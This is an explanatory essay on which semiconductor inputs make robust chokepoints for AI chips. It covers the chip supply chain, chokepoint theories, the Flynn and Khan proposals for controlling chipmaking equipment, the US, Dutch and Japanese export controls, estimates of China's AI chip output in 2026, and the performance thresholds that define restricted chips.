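# Which semiconductor items are robust chokepoints: tangibility, cost, tacit know-how and supplier concentration

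## How AI chips are made and what makes an input a chokepoint

A semiconductor chokepoint is an input to chipmaking that a buyer needs, cannot soon replace, and can get only from suppliers able to refuse. Most discussion of these chokepoints concerns AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. The most common kind is the data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit). In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Khan (2019) concluded that no country could make a leading AI chip using only domestic suppliers. Typically an American company designs the chip, a Taiwanese company makes it on Dutch, Japanese and American machines, and South Korean or American companies supply the memory.

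This division of labour gives governments leverage over one another. In 2019 the United States persuaded the Dutch government to block sales of the most advanced lithography machines to China, and in October 2022 it extended its own restrictions to many more kinds of chipmaking equipment, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the AI policy think tank IAPS. China has comparable leverage through its control of gallium and several other minerals.

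A government that refuses to sell an input also gives the buyer a reason to make it at home. Some chokepoints may therefore last only until a government uses them. A robust chokepoint is one that still gives leverage years after suppliers begin to refuse sales. People who agree on which inputs are scarce today disagree considerably about which are robust.

### From design file to finished chip

According to *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021), a single chip often takes more than 1,000 production steps and crosses borders 70 or more times before it reaches a customer.

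Engineers start by designing the chip. They specify what it must do, draw a schematic of connected components, turn the schematic into a physical layout of transistors and wires, and check that the layout will work. Until the 1970s they could draw the layout by hand. A modern chip has billions of transistors, so designers depend on electronic design automation (EDA) software, and *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) names Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA as its main suppliers. Designers also license ready-made blocks of circuitry (core intellectual property), mainly from Arm, a Japanese-owned company based in Britain. Nvidia leads in designing data-centre GPUs. It owns no fab (a factory that makes chips), so it has to fit each layout to the manufacturing process of the fab it hires. This requires the fab's "process design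 kit", a package of rules and component models for that process.

The finished layout is a file, which a mask maker writes onto photomasks, plates that each carry the circuit pattern for one step. Each set of masks works for only one chip design. Japanese and American firms lead in advanced masks. The electron-beam machines that write the masks come mainly from two Japanese companies, JEOL and NuFlare, according to *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, Lin's guide to the less famous chokepoints.

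Meanwhile a furnace grows a cylinder of silicon, and a wafer maker slices it into discs. Japanese firms lead here too. The discs, or wafers, go to the fab, where they travel round a loop of machines dozens of times, gaining one layer on each pass:

- A deposition tool lays a thin film of material on the wafer. Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American, lead in most types.
- A coating tool, usually from Tokyo Electron, spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, over the film. Japanese companies dominate the most advanced resists, and Defense One (2024), a US defence news outlet, notes that even South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers depend on them.
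- A lithography scanner shines light onto the resist in the pattern of the mask, and parts of the resist then dissolve. ASML, a Dutch company, leads.
- An etching tool carves the exposed pattern into the film below. Lam Research, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron lead. On some passes an ion implanter drives atoms into the layer instead.
- Other machines strip off the resist, clean the wafer and polish it flat for the next layer.

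Inspection tools, for which the American firm KLA is the leading supplier, check the wafer for errors throughout.

Lithography gets most of the attention because it largely determines how small a chip's features can be, and so which node (generation of chipmaking technology) a fab can reach. ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which fabs need to mass-produce chips at 5 nanometres (nm) and below. Each scanner is about the size of a bus and can cost nearly $400 million. ASML and Japan's Nikon sell the older immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, which fabs can use to make chips down to about 7 nm at extra cost. Among companies with leading-edge fabs, Taiwan's TSMC is ahead of Samsung and Intel.

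An AI processor needs memory beside it that can supply data fast enough. This memory, called high-bandwidth memory, is a stack of chips that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make in their own fabs. In the last stage, packaging, a machine saws the wafer into separate chips, and the packager mounts each processor next to its memory stacks on a shared base with very dense wiring. TSMC leads in this advanced packaging as well.

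Packaging also shows how fast a list of chokepoints can go out of date. In 2021, Khan and colleagues described assembly, testing and packaging as labour-intensive work with the lowest barriers to entry in the supply chain. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured the concentration of each layer of the AI supply chain on a common index and found advanced packaging among the most concentrated. Ordinary packaging is still fairly easy, but AI chips now use advanced packaging instead.

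### Hubs, and the power to cut others off

Khan's 2019 brief cites two theories in support of the word "choke-point". The better known comes from *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), which treats the world economy as a network of nodes (firms, banks or exchanges) joined by ties. Real networks grow lopsided because newcomers connect to nodes that already have many ties, some services become more valuable as more people use them, and firms at the centre learn more than firms at the edge. Eventually most of the traffic runs through a few hubs. If every node had about the same number of ties, closing one would do little harm, since traffic would go round it.

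Businesses build these hubs to save money, with no thought of coercion. But a state with authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or deny others access to it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

A state has this power only if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions able to give the order. Farrell and Newman compare SWIFT with the internet. SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels, carries payment messages for nearly all the world's major banks, and the United States and its European allies could cut a country off from it as long as they agreed. Many of the internet's hubs are on American soil, and American agencies read a great deal of the traffic, which gave the United States a panopticon. It did not have a chokepoint, because it had no legal mechanism for ordering companies to shut another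 state out.

Chips resemble the SWIFT case more than the internet case. The sole seller of EUV scanners is under Dutch jurisdiction, so the United States needs either Dutch consent or some legal claim of its own. Farrell and Newman acknowledge that their argument does not extend to the oil market, which has many sellers and no single point of control. They also acknowledge that targets react. When Washington cut the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE off from its suppliers, the Chinese government began to rethink its reliance on foreign chips altogether.

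The theory fits chips less well in one respect, because the network effect that protects SWIFT mostly doesn't protect ASML. A rival to SWIFT is worth little until thousands of banks join it, whereas a working Chinese scanner would be useful to a Chinese fab even if nobody else bought one. A theory of chip chokepoints therefore has to explain ASML's position mainly by other barriers.

The other theory helps with that. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, ask which goods deserve a government's attention, and they offer a formula:

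Strategic level = Importance × Externality × Nationalization

Importance is the good's economic or military use. The externality is a cost or benefit that private buyers don't count. A phone maker, for example, picks the best supplier without considering the risk to the whole country if that supplier is cut off. Nationalization is the degree to which the effect falls on one nation rather than equally on its rivals. Strategic value is the product of these three terms, so it is zero if any of them is zero. Ding and Dafoe's example is the M240 machine gun, which infantry units need, but most countries can build or buy it so easily that it has no strategic value in their sense.

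Two of the externalities they describe matter for chips. In the "dependency" kind, a good is essential, has few substitutes and comes from a concentrated set of suppliers, so a cutoff hurts. In the "cumulative" kind, economies of scale, long investment and learning by doing keep newcomers out, as with aircraft engines, their standard example. Dependency gives a supplier leverage when it first cuts off supply, but the supplier will still have that leverage five or ten years later only if the cumulative kind applies too.

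### Licences, denial and foreign-made goods

In this field, export control is the domestic institution that Farrell and Newman's theory requires. A seller must get an export licence from its government before shipping a controlled item abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides whether to grant one. A licence may be required because of the item itself (an EUV scanner), the buyer (Huawei, which is on a blacklist called the entity list) or the use (making advanced AI chips).

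Whether a licence requirement blocks a sale depends on how officials review the application. Under a presumption of denial, they reject it unless there is a strong reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application, and Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, observed that they typically approved those for chipmaking equipment. CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints* suggests that the older rules held back little, since American toolmakers filed seven licence applications to sell to China in 2018 and the government approved them all.

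The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods that companies make abroad with American technology, software or tools. A Japanese toolmaker that used American machines or software to build a tool may need a licence from Washington to ship it to China. Without a rule like this, an American firm can often avoid a purely American control by shipping from a foreign plant. Applied Materials, for example, does about half of its manufacturing in Singapore. CSET warns that the rule also gives both foreign and American firms a reason to remove American technology from their products.

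### Essential, withheld, irreplaceable

Writers on chokepoints often conflate three questions: whether an item is essential, whether its suppliers can withhold it, and whether it will stay hard to replace. Khan's 2021 paper defines chokepoints as elements necessary for advanced chips and "for now, only available from the United States and its allies". This definition covers the first two questions but addresses the third only with the words "for now".

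An item's price is a poor guide to whether it is essential, which depends on what happens to output without it. Akimitsu argues that most upstream inputs are such a small part of a chip's cost that even a steep price rise would barely affect the cost of the final product. But losing such an input altogether would stop production. Photoresist, for example, costs far less than a scanner, but a fab cannot make chips without it.

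An input can also be more or less essential. CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* states flatly that older chips are not effective substitutes for advanced ones. The estimates in Khan's 2021 paper vary with the node at which a buyer is cut off. They compare the cost of computing on older chips with the cost on 5 nm chips, the best available at the time.

| Buyer loses access to chips at or below | Cost of the chips still available, relative to 5 nm |
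|---|---|
| 45 nm | about 25 times |
| 28 nm | about 13 times |
| 16 nm | about 5 times |
| 5 nm | less than 2 times |

On these figures, a buyer limited to nodes above 45 nm cannot compete in large-scale AI, while a determined government might well pay the extra cost of using 7 nm chips. The most advanced chips have improved since 2021, so 7 nm is now further behind, but how essential a machine is still depends on how far behind the buyer falls without it.

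Whether an item is withheld depends on its sellers and their governments. An essential item with a single maker can still be sold freely because licensing officers approve the sales or because one government in the group will not restrict it. The seven approvals of 2018 were for equipment that the rules already covered.

The strength of a chokepoint also depends on how long a buyer would need to replace the input. A few months after the October 2022 controls, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had no doubt about American dominance in the short term but expected the chokepoints to become vulnerable over time (CNAS 2023). High concentration of supply is weak evidence that an input is hard to replace. Japanese firms dominate the market for wafer handlers, the robots that move wafers, but Lin notes that the technology is relatively simple and that American, South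 Korean, Taiwanese, French and Chinese firms also make them. Gallium is harder to judge. Its production is more concentrated than almost anything else in the AI supply chain, but it is a trace by-product of common aluminium ores. Akimitsu concludes that the concentration comes from refining capacity, which other countries could build, and not from geology.

### Four criteria

Policy writers repeatedly cite four properties to explain why one item would make a better chokepoint than another: it is a physical object, it costs a great deal to develop and make, making it takes unwritten skill, and it has few suppliers. The list is drawn from several papers published from 2019 to 2021, most of them by CSET, and has no canonical source. The closest is Flynn (2020), *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*. Its two paragraphs on chipmaking equipment mention the machines' physical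 size and rarity, the billions of dollars in research behind them, the decades of production experience, and the small number of firms, but do not present these as a test.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives a similar list. It argues that governments can regulate computing power more easily than data or algorithms because computing power is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and the product of a concentrated supply chain. Those properties affect whether a government can control access, but not whether the other side can build its own chips, which depends partly on cost and know-how.

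**Tangibility makes export refusals enforceable**, because a government can stop only the items it can find. Flynn contrasts AI software, much of which companies give away online, with lithography machines, which customs officers could count because a single firm was then making a few dozen a year. Khan's 2021 paper adds that chipmaking machines fill rooms, break easily and usually need the maker's engineers to install them. It reported no precedent for anyone in China diverting one to a forbidden fab. Design files are harder to control because they fit on a drive.

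The distinction between physical and intangible inputs is less sharp than it looks, though. EDA software is easy to copy, but a stolen copy becomes outdated because designers need versions that match each new manufacturing process, and the software vendor and the fab develop those versions together. Physical items can also reveal how they work. CSET's *China’s Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* describes taking imported machines apart as an important source of explicit knowledge, the kind that engineers can write down. Physical items also differ in how long they last. A fab uses up photoresist and must keep buying more, whereas a scanner keeps working for years after the seller cuts off sales.

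**High fixed costs deter entry.** A firm must pay to develop the item and build the plant before its first sale, and it can recover that money only over a large volume. According to IAPS, ASML spent €6 billion and 17 years bringing EUV to market, and a new fab costs $10–20 billion. An entrant has to spend on that scale while established firms, which have already paid these costs, hold the customers. Khan and Flynn (2020) show the effect over time in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. As of 2019, 94 companies made or planned to make chips at 180 nm or smaller, but only three at 5 nm.

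All this assumes that the entrant wants to make a profit. A state may enter anyway if it is willing to accept the loss for the sake of security. It would still have to spend a lot, but the cost would no longer keep it out.

**Tacit know-how slows copying.** Some skill comes only from doing the work and from working beside people who have done it. An engineer with the drawings, a sample machine and enough money may still build a tool that breaks down too often or ruins too many wafers. Khan makes the boldest claim about this in an endnote to a 2019 brief, calling missing know-how the critical bottleneck for China's chip industry, ahead of blueprints, funding and products to take apart. Khan bases this on CSET's analysis and conversations with experts, and acknowledges that nobody knew how long China would need to acquire the skill if it made a concerted effort. Ding and Dafoe cite a parallel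 from weapons research, where the knowledge needed to build stealth fighters is spread through whole organisations, so a rival cannot get it by stealing blueprints or even by kidnapping engineers. A rival can still hire engineers in large numbers, and Khan and Flynn report that China's chipmakers recruited perhaps a thousand from Taiwan.

Tacit know-how is the hardest of the criteria to measure. Cost can be measured in euros and concentration by the number of firms, but the main evidence of know-how is how long others take to catch up, so it is easy to invoke after the fact.

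**Supplier concentration makes a refusal to sell effective.** A buyer refused by one of ten suppliers can go to the other nine, but has no alternative if the only supplier refuses. Concentration by country matters as much as concentration by firm, because governments forbid sales. The Dutch government can block sales of EUV scanners on its own. Blocking immersion DUV scanners also requires Japan, and blocking etching or inspection tools may require more countries.

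The four criteria are linked. Tacit know-how slows development, which raises its cost, and high cost drives firms out until only a few remain. High scores on all four are therefore not four independent pieces of evidence. Supplier concentration is largely a result of the other barriers, and it can also change the most abruptly. Once a single new supplier outside the group refusing to sell has a product that works well enough, that refusal loses most of its effect.

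## The case for controlling chipmaking machines

In a February 2020 brief, written when officials in Washington were starting to consider export controls on AI, Flynn argued that governments should block exports of the machines that make advanced chips but still allow exports of most of the chips themselves. Flynn compared five possible targets for controls: AI software, algorithms, data sets, chips and chipmaking equipment. Flynn concluded that only equipment is likely to be "a highly effective point of export control".

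Flynn sets no formal test but repeatedly uses three considerations. A control has to be able to stop the item from spreading. It should not harm the country imposing it more than it harms the target, and it should not drive the target to make a substitute.

A ban on AI software would have done badly on the first two. In 2020 the term mostly meant free code libraries for building AI systems, which American companies were giving away. Outside programmers improved the code for free, new employees already knew how to use it, and a popular library helped sell the company's other products. These companies wanted the code copied as widely as possible, so they lacked the reason to fight piracy that a firm selling software has. A ban would have cut American researchers off from the people improving the code while everyone else carried on. It might also have put off foreign engineers, at a time when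 immigrants made up more than half of Silicon Valley's technology workers.

Algorithms and data sets were also poor targets for controls. Many of the algorithms were decades old, and anyone could read about them in published research. Most data sets had no military use, and existing rules already covered those that did. The rules also covered specialised programs for tasks such as surveillance, whose makers sell them and want to prevent copying. This part of the argument is dated, because Flynn assumed that a trained system does one narrow task, and the leading models of 2026 are both trained and general. But they are still files that a thief can copy.

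Chips are physical, so customs officers can stop them at a border, but Flynn objects that controlling them can push China to make its own. If a Chinese buyer cannot get American chips but Chinese fabs can still buy the best foreign machines, China has both a motive to make the chips at home and the means to do it, and the money that would have gone to the American seller helps pay for the replacement. Flynn's example is a Chinese supercomputer that ended up with Chinese processors in place of Intel's. Flynn therefore wanted controls on the machines in place first, so that China would lack the means to replace the chips. China would go on importing chips from the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and those countries could refuse particular buyers, such as a weapons laboratory, with less risk of creating a rival industry.

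In 2020 American firms had 47 percent of the chipmaking equipment market, Japanese firms 30 percent and Dutch firms 17 percent. Flynn points out that existing controls had not led China to replace much foreign equipment, probably because the equipment is so difficult and expensive to make. This evidence is weak because officials usually granted licences for machines a generation or two behind the best, so Chinese fabs had little need for replacements. Nobody yet knew how China would respond to an outright refusal.

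### Khan's order of controls

Khan turned the position into a plan in January 2021. It has three goals, in order, with a set of options under each.

| Goal | What to withhold | When |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the building of Chinese fabs | Lithography scanners, other chipmaking tools, or both; photomasks, photoresists and mask-making machines; EDA support for Chinese fabs | First |
| Slow Chinese chip design | EDA software and design licences; the process design kits that Chinese EDA firms need | If controls on fabs fail or prove politically impossible |
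| Control access to advanced chips | Chips for military and repressive uses, including those made abroad with American tools, software or designs; designs for Chinese fabs to make; large purchases of cloud computing | Once China depends on foreign chips or designs |

Fabs come first because Khan expected controls on their inputs to work better than controls on design. China's spending was another reason to focus on fabs. Of its first $12.7 billion in chip subsidies, 65 percent went to fabs, 17 percent to designers and only 8 percent to equipment and materials, so state money was helping Chinese fabs buy foreign machines.

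The plan calls for officials to presume denial instead of weighing each license application. All the producing countries would act together, and they would control only items that China cannot make. Fabs in China owned by American, Taiwanese or South Korean companies could keep buying machines if they obeyed the rules on chips.

Controlling **lithography alone** is the simplest version of the first goal, because Washington would need only the Dutch and Japanese governments to agree to withhold both EUV and immersion DUV scanners. Officials can decide how far back to hold a buyer by choosing which scanners to withhold. This version also saves them work, because a fab that cannot get the scanner for a production line has no reason to buy the line's etching and deposition tools.

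Choosing the node is harder. A ban on EUV scanners alone might stay effective for more than a decade, but it would raise China's computing costs the least. Controls starting at 45 nm would be the most ambitious, but SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, already had substantial capacity at that node. Khan thought controls starting at 28 or 16 nm would stay effective for longer. The choice also affects how much toolmakers lose in sales. Khan projected that Chinese fabs would spend $9.6 billion in 2021 on equipment for 45 nm and below, $1.1 billion on equipment for 16 nm and below, and nothing on equipment for 5 nm.

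Controlling several kinds of tool deals with two weaknesses in the lithography plan. The Dutch might refuse to join, and China could put all its money into the one missing machine. If the Dutch stayed out, the United States and Japan could still restrict certain etching tools, ion implanters and inspection tools. Khan expected these controls to work for a shorter time. Some of those tools serve several nodes, and they are also the ones China had the best prospects of making.

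If every government joined, they could withhold all the tools that China cannot make, which Khan describes as insurance against a Chinese breakthrough in lithography. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, a Chinese lithography firm, had reportedly built a 90 nm scanner and was planning an immersion model for 28 nm, with less than a third of the throughput of the leading machines. Khan did not expect a commercial Chinese EUV scanner for at least ten years but allowed that one could come sooner. If it did, and only lithography tools were being withheld, Chinese fabs could buy everything else abroad and start production. A wider ban would keep them from starting production with a scanner alone. It would also make it easier for the United States, which makes neither EUV nor immersion scanners, to ask the Dutch and Japanese to give up sales, because American companies would be giving up sales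 too.

Khan also thought that China might "balk at the expense and difficulty" of replacing every tool at once and go back to importing chips, but China has kept switching to domestic tools. Chinese industry figures in TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) show the domestic share of chipmaking equipment used in China rising from 25 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025, with etching and film deposition above 40 percent. These figures cover the whole country, so they do not show that an advanced production line could run on Chinese tools. But they suggest that controls on the easier machines are becoming less useful. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) predicted that Chinese firms would win the market for those machines whatever Western governments did. It proposed letting Western companies compete for that market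 and having governments jointly withhold only the harder tools.

Controls on materials could take effect faster than controls on machines, because a ban on photoresist could shrink production on existing lines. Khan would also ban advanced photomasks and the machines that write them, so that China could not easily make its own masks.

Controls on **EDA software and design licences** are mostly a fallback, except for controls on the work EDA firms do for fabs. Khan proposes stopping American firms from adapting their programs to the processes of advanced Chinese fabs, since nobody can use a fab without software that produces designs for it. Export law may not cover this work, because the fab sends its process data to the software firm and may get no technology in return.

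Denying the software to Chinese chip designers is a separate, riskier step. American firms had 96 percent of the EDA market, but designers can pirate the programs, and American software firms would lose paying customers. A ban on design licences would similarly cost American and British design firms revenue. Khan would therefore use these measures only if controls on equipment and materials failed, and then only for the most advanced or sensitive designs.

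### What governments adopted

The controls came in stages:

- **2019:** The Dutch government decided not to renew ASML's licence to ship EUV scanners to China. Khan expected this to hold Chinese fabs at 7 nm.
- **2020:** The United States extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that fabs anywhere make for Huawei. TSMC complied.
- **October 2022:** New American rules restricted China's access to advanced chips and also to the equipment for making them, as Fortune (2025) recounts.
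- **2023:** The United States tightened those rules and added several kinds of deposition tool. Under American pressure, Japan and the Netherlands introduced equipment controls of their own.
- **December 2024:** The United States restricted further equipment, along with high-bandwidth memory.

Flynn recommended stronger equipment controls before any broad controls on chips, and Khan recommended that chips remain on sale for civilian use. From October 2022 the United States instead withheld chips and equipment at the same time. This gave Chinese buyers a reason to support domestic chipmakers while those chipmakers could still import many of the machines they needed.

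Coverage was also patchier than in Khan's plan. According to Patel and colleagues, in October 2024 only a few kinds of tool, such as EUV scanners, were off limits to all of China. For most others, the American rules depended on the buyer or what the buyer meant to make. Japan and the Netherlands had generally matched the country-wide bans but not the restrictions on particular buyers and uses. IAPS notes that ASML can still sell some capable immersion DUV scanners in China, and that Huawei has obtained them through affiliated companies. American toolmakers' foreign plants remain another gap. Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* found that China's 2025 imports of chipmaking equipment from Malaysia and Singapore exceeded those from the United States. In *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (July 2026), Chen and Tozzi were still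 urging Washington to rally its partners.

Khan had predicted that toolmakers would lose little in the long run. The world needs about the same number of chips wherever the fabs are, so fabs elsewhere would eventually buy the machines that Chinese fabs could not. Patel and colleagues found American toolmakers' revenues near record highs two years after the 2022 rules. The main reason was that Chinese chipmakers were stockpiling machines in case the rules became stricter. Because those revenues include sales that the controls failed to stop, they are a poor guide to what a complete ban would cost.

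### China's output in 2026

Supporters of the machine controls now point to how few AI chips China makes. IAPS puts Chinese production in 2026 at 1–2 percent of what American companies produce, though its explainer gives no method for the figure.

In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, updated in September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated how much high-bandwidth memory Huawei could get from Chinese makers, old stockpiles and smugglers. Epoch considers this memory the scarcest input. It calculated how many Ascend processors, Huawei's AI chips, the memory would support, then added the Ascend chips that use slower memory. Its median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, compared with 5.9 million chips from Nvidia.

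Because the chips differ in speed, Epoch AI converted both totals into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a model that began shipping in 2022) with the same arithmetic capacity. Huawei's output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei makes just under 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. The figure rises to 6 percent at the ends of Epoch's ranges that most favor Huawei. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, also gives 4 percent for 2026, using a deliberately generous assumption of two million Huawei chips.

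These figures are higher than the 1–2 percent from IAPS partly because Epoch AI compares only Huawei with Nvidia and includes Ascend chips that contain foreign parts. IAPS compares all of China's domestic production with that of all American companies. Epoch expects that Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory.

Epoch has also studied a single site, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) identified and measured the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the computers could draw. They used Huawei's past sales to infer which chips it had installed. Their November 2026 estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. This is about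 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

A comparison of the largest sites reflects how concentrated a country's chips are as well as how many it has, and Patel and colleagues observed in 2024 that China's were scattered. Controls on chipmaking machines also limit only the chips China can make, and it uses many that were made elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in China, against 72 percent in the United States. Its median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total through 2025.

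The chips China does make are good enough for serious commercial use. In December 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). A Chinese-language report by 连 (2026), *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*, gives DeepSeek's figures for live traffic on the 950DT, the newest Ascend chip. With inputs averaging 98,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the median wait for an answer to begin is 277 milliseconds, and the answer then arrives at 138 tokens a second.

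This performance counts against any claim that machine controls would keep China from making useful AI chips. The low estimates of output could still be right, because a chip can work well and be scarce. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported that Huawei could not spare chips for foreign buyers. DeepSeek reportedly plans a cluster of at least 160,000 950DTs (TechNode, 2026, *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*). By Epoch AI's figures, a 950DT has about half the arithmetic capacity of an H100, so the cluster would be roughly the size of Horinger. It would also use half of the roughly 320,000 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

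*Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) is harder to reconcile with the low estimates. It describes a 1-gigawatt site that the Chinese AI developer Z.ai has filled entirely with Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 170 megawatts of power for computing at the Horinger site, about a sixth as much. But Z.ai has switched on only part of its site, and the clusters James mentions have about 10,000 chips each, far fewer than a gigawatt could run.

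### How much the machine controls explain

These controls did not create the gap between China and the leading chipmakers, which predates most of them, but they may have kept it from closing. In January 2021 Khan estimated that China's best fabs, which were making small numbers of 14 nm chips, were six years behind the leaders. In October 2024 Patel and colleagues put the gap at about five years. The Dutch refusal of 2019 cannot explain the earlier lag, because fabs do not need EUV scanners to make 14 nm chips.

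Epoch AI breaks down the difference in output between Nvidia and a Huawei that uses only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory:

| Nvidia's advantage in | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable high-bandwidth memory | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of that memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power (the product of the two) | about 200 times | about 100 times |

Most of the 2026 gap is therefore a shortage of memory. Machine controls contribute to it, since memory makers also need restricted tools, but there are at least two other causes. The United States has restricted sales of the memory itself since December 2024, and Chinese firms have only recently started to make it in quantity. Epoch AI does not separate these causes, so its model cannot show how much of the shortage is due to machine controls.

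The effect of lithography is easier to see. SMIC's most advanced process in mass production packs about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as the TSMC process for Nvidia's next chips. SMIC also has to expose a layer several times to make fine features with immersion DUV scanners, which slows production and raises costs. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably gave the Ascend 950 smaller dies (pieces of silicon) than its predecessor had because defects make large ones fail too often on SMIC's process. By 2028, when China should have more memory, weaker chips will account for much more of the gap. Even then, the machines explain only part of it, since Nvidia's lead also comes from chip design and packaging.

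Horinger is a poor test of the machine controls because most of its chips are Ascend 910Cs. According to Epoch AI, many of these contain processor dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC through a shell company, as well as South Korean memory. The site's capacity therefore depends partly on evasion and stockpiling. The Ascend 950 is a better test, since Epoch expects it to rely far more on SMIC, which makes these chips with immersion DUV scanners. Khan wanted to withhold those scanners, but suppliers kept selling some of them. DeepSeek's live traffic is therefore evidence of what China can do under incomplete controls, but it doesn't show what China could do under the controls Khan proposed.

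Chinese chips are also held back by their software, which has little to do with chipmaking machines. Epoch AI describes the programs that developers need for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented. DeepSeek once tried to train a model on Ascend chips, with Huawei's engineers on hand, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek now runs a finished model for users on the 950DT, but that is a different task from training one.

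The machine controls probably explain China's difficulty in getting beyond 5–7 nm better than they explain the small number of AI chips it made in 2026. Epoch AI expects that SMIC will be unable to print anything denser than a 5 nm equivalent until at least the end of the decade, because China is unlikely to have its own advanced lithography machines before then. Flynn's claim that China would struggle to replace the equipment has held up for EUV scanners, which China has been unable to buy for seven years. The claim remains untested for immersion DUV scanners because the sellers have never completely stopped supplying them to China.

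## The case for controlling finished AI chips

A ban on chipmaking machines works slowly because Chinese fabs can keep using the machines they already own, while a ban on finished chips takes effect with the next order. A company that planned to fill a data centre with Nvidia processors then has to leave the racks empty or buy slower ones.

A chip ban also affects AI developers more directly than a scanner ban. Withholding a scanner reduces the supply of wafers, then of processors, and only then of computing power. Withholding processors immediately cuts off computing power, which developers need to run models as well as to train them. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues cite an Amazon estimate that running finished models made up 90 percent of its cloud division's machine-learning work. Someone who steals a model's files therefore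 still needs many chips to offer it to millions of users.

### Four properties of computing hardware

Sastry and colleagues compare computing power with data, algorithms and skilled people on four properties.

- **Detectability:** Large AI systems need thousands of chips in one place. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, before counting cooling and networking, and fills a building that satellites can see. An owner could still hide one underground or inside a factory, and a satellite image does not show what the computers are doing.
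- **Excludability:** Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot have the same computing power at the same time. Anyone can copy an algorithm once it is public. The American government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.
- **Quantifiability:** Officials can count chips and measure their speed. They have no comparable way to measure a researcher's talent.
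- **Supply chain concentration:** In 2020 TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for chips at 10 nm and below, and Nvidia has had more than 90 percent of the market for data-centre GPUs.

By the authors' own ratings, computing power scores "high" on all four properties, while data, algorithms and talent do not get a single "high".

This list only partly overlaps with the four criteria for a robust chokepoint. Detectability and excludability follow largely from tangibility, and supply chain concentration is the same as supplier concentration. Quantifiability matches none of the criteria, but it matters a good deal for writing rules. Cost and tacit know-how are missing from the list, so it gives little reason to think governments will still be able to ration chips in ten years.

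The paper's proposals include a chip registry, reporting rules for cloud companies and subsidised computing for universities. It does not argue for export bans, and it warns that denying chips to China strengthens the incentive to build a supply chain with no American involvement. Flynn similarly objects that chip controls backfire if the buyer can still get the machines.

### How the rules define a restricted chip

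American rules define restricted chips mainly by their specifications. The main measure is "total processing performance", or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

An Nvidia H200 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The H100 has the same TPP but less memory.

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it reached two limits, one on an early form of this score and one on how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept nearly all the processing power of its best chips but could be sold legally in China because their links were slower. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

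A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the link test, so slowing a chip's links no longer helped it avoid the controls. It also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. Without this limit, a company could have split a powerful processor into several small ones, each below the TPP limit.

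Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which lighter restrictions began. It does only about a seventh as much arithmetic as an H100, but it reads its memory faster. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic when a chip runs a language model, so the H20 was more useful than you would expect from its TPP.

| Rule | Main limits | What Nvidia could sell |
|---|---|---|
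| October 2022 | TPP of 4,800 together with links of 600 gigabytes a second | H800, with links of 400 gigabytes a second |
| October 2023 | TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 for the densest chips | H20, with a TPP of 2,368 |
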